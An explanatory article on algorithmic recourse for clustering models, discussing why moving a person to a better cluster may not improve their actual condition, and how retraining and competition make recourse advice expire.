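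König and his co-authors instead require a high probability that the person's real condition will improve, so the advice can only target causes of that condition. In one simulation, a model predicted programming skill. Counterfactuals and ordinary causal recourse recommended only changes to the applicant's profile on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, such as adding more commits (saved code changes). Almost nobody who followed this advice became a better programmer. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or more experience, which took more effort but usually worked.

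Clustering has no true label, so it isn't obvious what y would be. It could be the cluster itself, but then every move to the desired cluster would count as an improvement by definition, and the distinction would disappear. It could also be a hidden type that the cluster is supposed to represent, such as a subtype of a disease. This requires evidence that the type exists, and a patient may care less about her type than about how long she will live. The most useful choice is an outcome outside the clustering, such as survival, pain or the ability to repay a loan, but someone has to choose and measure it. König and his co-authors list vaguely defined targets, such as those in hiring, among the open problems of their method, and in clustering the target is usually not defined at all.

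The choice matters because a drug can move a patient to another cluster by changing only a marker of the disease. Suppose a clinic clusters patients by the level of a protein in their blood and calls the clusters "mild" and "severe", with a border at 30 units. The disease damages tissue, and the damage raises the protein. If a drug blocks production of the protein and lowers a patient's level from 45 to 20, she moves to the "mild" cluster, but the drug doesn't affect the damage.

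The counterfactual "a level below 30" is valid, and the drug achieves it. The drug would also count as causal recourse, because the causal model of the features correctly predicts that it will lower the protein and move her to the mild cluster. The failure is visible only if the model also includes the damage, or an outcome that depends on it. The patient might be worse off if her doctor sees "mild" and monitors her less often. Conversely, a drug that repaired the tissue while keeping the protein high would improve her health but leave her in the severe cluster.

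Lowering a marker can still be worthwhile if the marker itself does harm, as high blood pressure does. Neither the clustering nor a difference in outcomes between the clusters shows whether it does, since patients with low protein would live longer either way. A trial of the drug would have to measure health, and the number of patients who changed cluster would be at most a secondary result.

König and his co-authors argue for requiring improvement instead of acceptance, so that a person doesn't miss an easier way to improve just because the model's output doesn't reflect it. In medicine, this means a patient should ask what would improve her health, and the answer may not need to involve the cluster.

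### Where a change of cluster is a sensible aim

Unlike the patient with the low protein level, the shop's customer has no underlying condition to improve. She gets the premium offers as soon as the shop places her in B, so she could pay for her neighbours' shopping with her own card and collect the money from them. The shop might object, but she would not be deceiving herself, as the patient might.

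She still has to decide whether the offers are worth the extra 86 euros a month she would spend to join B, including the side effect on categories. Unless she wants the additional goods, the offers would have to save her a large part of that sum. The shop earns money when she follows the advice, so she has reason to treat it partly as advertising.

Credit segments lie between the two cases. If a lender sets its interest rates by cluster, a borrower benefits directly from moving to a better one. But she may do so without becoming better able to repay. For example, she could raise her credit score by opening credit card accounts she doesn't need, a trick mentioned in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). A larger loan could then harm both her and the lender. Good advice, such as to reduce her debts, should both move her to a better cluster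 and make her better able to repay.

For other clusters, changing membership makes no sense as an aim. Fawley and de Amorim, for example, tested VoICE on measurements of penguins. K-means recovered the penguin species quite well without being given them, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.79. A counterfactual can show how much longer a bird's flippers would have to be to put it in another cluster. But species influences flipper length, not the other way round, so longer flippers would not change the bird's species. The same applies to patients whose clusters reflect an inherited mutation. A treatment might change the activity of the genes that separate the clusters, and it might help, but the patients would still have the mutation.

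Fawley and de Amorim acknowledge this and call such results "profile-shift explanations". They make a similar point about their wholesale customer data, where a counterfactual describes a different pattern of purchases but not a move to a different region. A customer can change its purchases, so this is closer to a real option, but the data don't show whether the new cluster would bring any benefit. These counterfactuals can still be useful for describing how two clusters differ, as seen from a particular case.

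### Advice that expires

An applicant who follows advice usually reapplies months later, and by then the model may have changed, partly because other people followed the same advice. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that invites programmers to interviews based partly on their GitHub activity. If many rejected applicants use software to generate activity, it stops being a sign of skill. When the company retrains its model, the new version may give that activity no weight, in which case the applicants have wasted their effort.

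They tested this on college admissions data, with a causal graph that they assumed to be correct. After retraining, the model's acceptance rate for people who had followed the advice fell by nearly 80 per cent for counterfactuals and for ordinary causal recourse, but stayed the same for improvement-focused recourse. The test exaggerates how often this would happen, because the researchers deliberately made a consequence of ability easier to change than a cause. They also construct an example in which advice to change a cause fails. Rejected applicants are correctly advised to get a degree, but those who need this advice are less self-reliant than earlier graduates. Once a fifth of the training data comes from people who followed the advice, the retrained model rejects everyone with their profile.

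Repeated retraining can also bring a model toward a stable state. Avasarala and colleagues prove this for linear scoring models, provided that people don't respond too strongly to the advice and the errors and costs meet certain conditions. In their experiments on credit data, models that accounted for causal effects gave people less reason to manipulate features that don't affect their ability to repay.

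These results concern models that predict an outcome. Refitting k-means instead moves the centres to where the customers now are, regardless of whether high spending still predicts anything. This can make the advice easier or harder to fulfil.

Suppose ten new customers start where the shop's customer did and raise their spending to 84 euros while keeping to four categories. If the shop refits the clusters on them and the original six, the best solution places all ten in B. The border moves, so the next customer who buys from four categories needs to spend only about 72 euros to join B. But the average spending in B falls from 100 to 87 euros, and the shop may decide that B no longer deserves premium offers. A refit from unlucky starting centres could also leave all ten in C, where they would miss the offers.

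The advice that allows for the side effect on categories is even less durable. If only this customer follows it and moves to (11.6, 8.3) or slightly past, she ends up so far from everyone else that the best refit gives her a cluster of her own and divides the six original customers into low and high spenders. The B she wanted to join then no longer exists in its old form. In a shop with thousands of customers, a large group would have to follow the same advice to have this effect.

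When the benefit is scarce, competition makes advice go out of date even sooner. *Setting the Right Expectations* (Fonseca, Bell and colleagues, 2023) simulated 100 applicants for ten places per round, with eight to twelve newcomers joining each time. It measured the share of people reaching the previous round's threshold who got a place. This share was close to zero where people could easily follow the advice exactly and at least nine newcomers arrived per round, and only a few settings gave reliable results over 50 rounds. K-means does not limit the size of a cluster, so the shop has this problem only if it has a fixed number of offers. It might then serve the biggest spenders in B first, leaving a customer who had just crossed the border with nothing.

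König and colleagues argue that advice needs either unlimited validity or a clear expiry date. A lender that promises to honour old advice may have to give good terms to people who haven't become more likely to repay. The shop can make such a promise more easily, because B has no true membership for the shop to get wrong. It could promise the customer the premium offers until the end of the year if she spends at least 84 euros a month on no more than four categories, whatever cluster the next refit puts her in.
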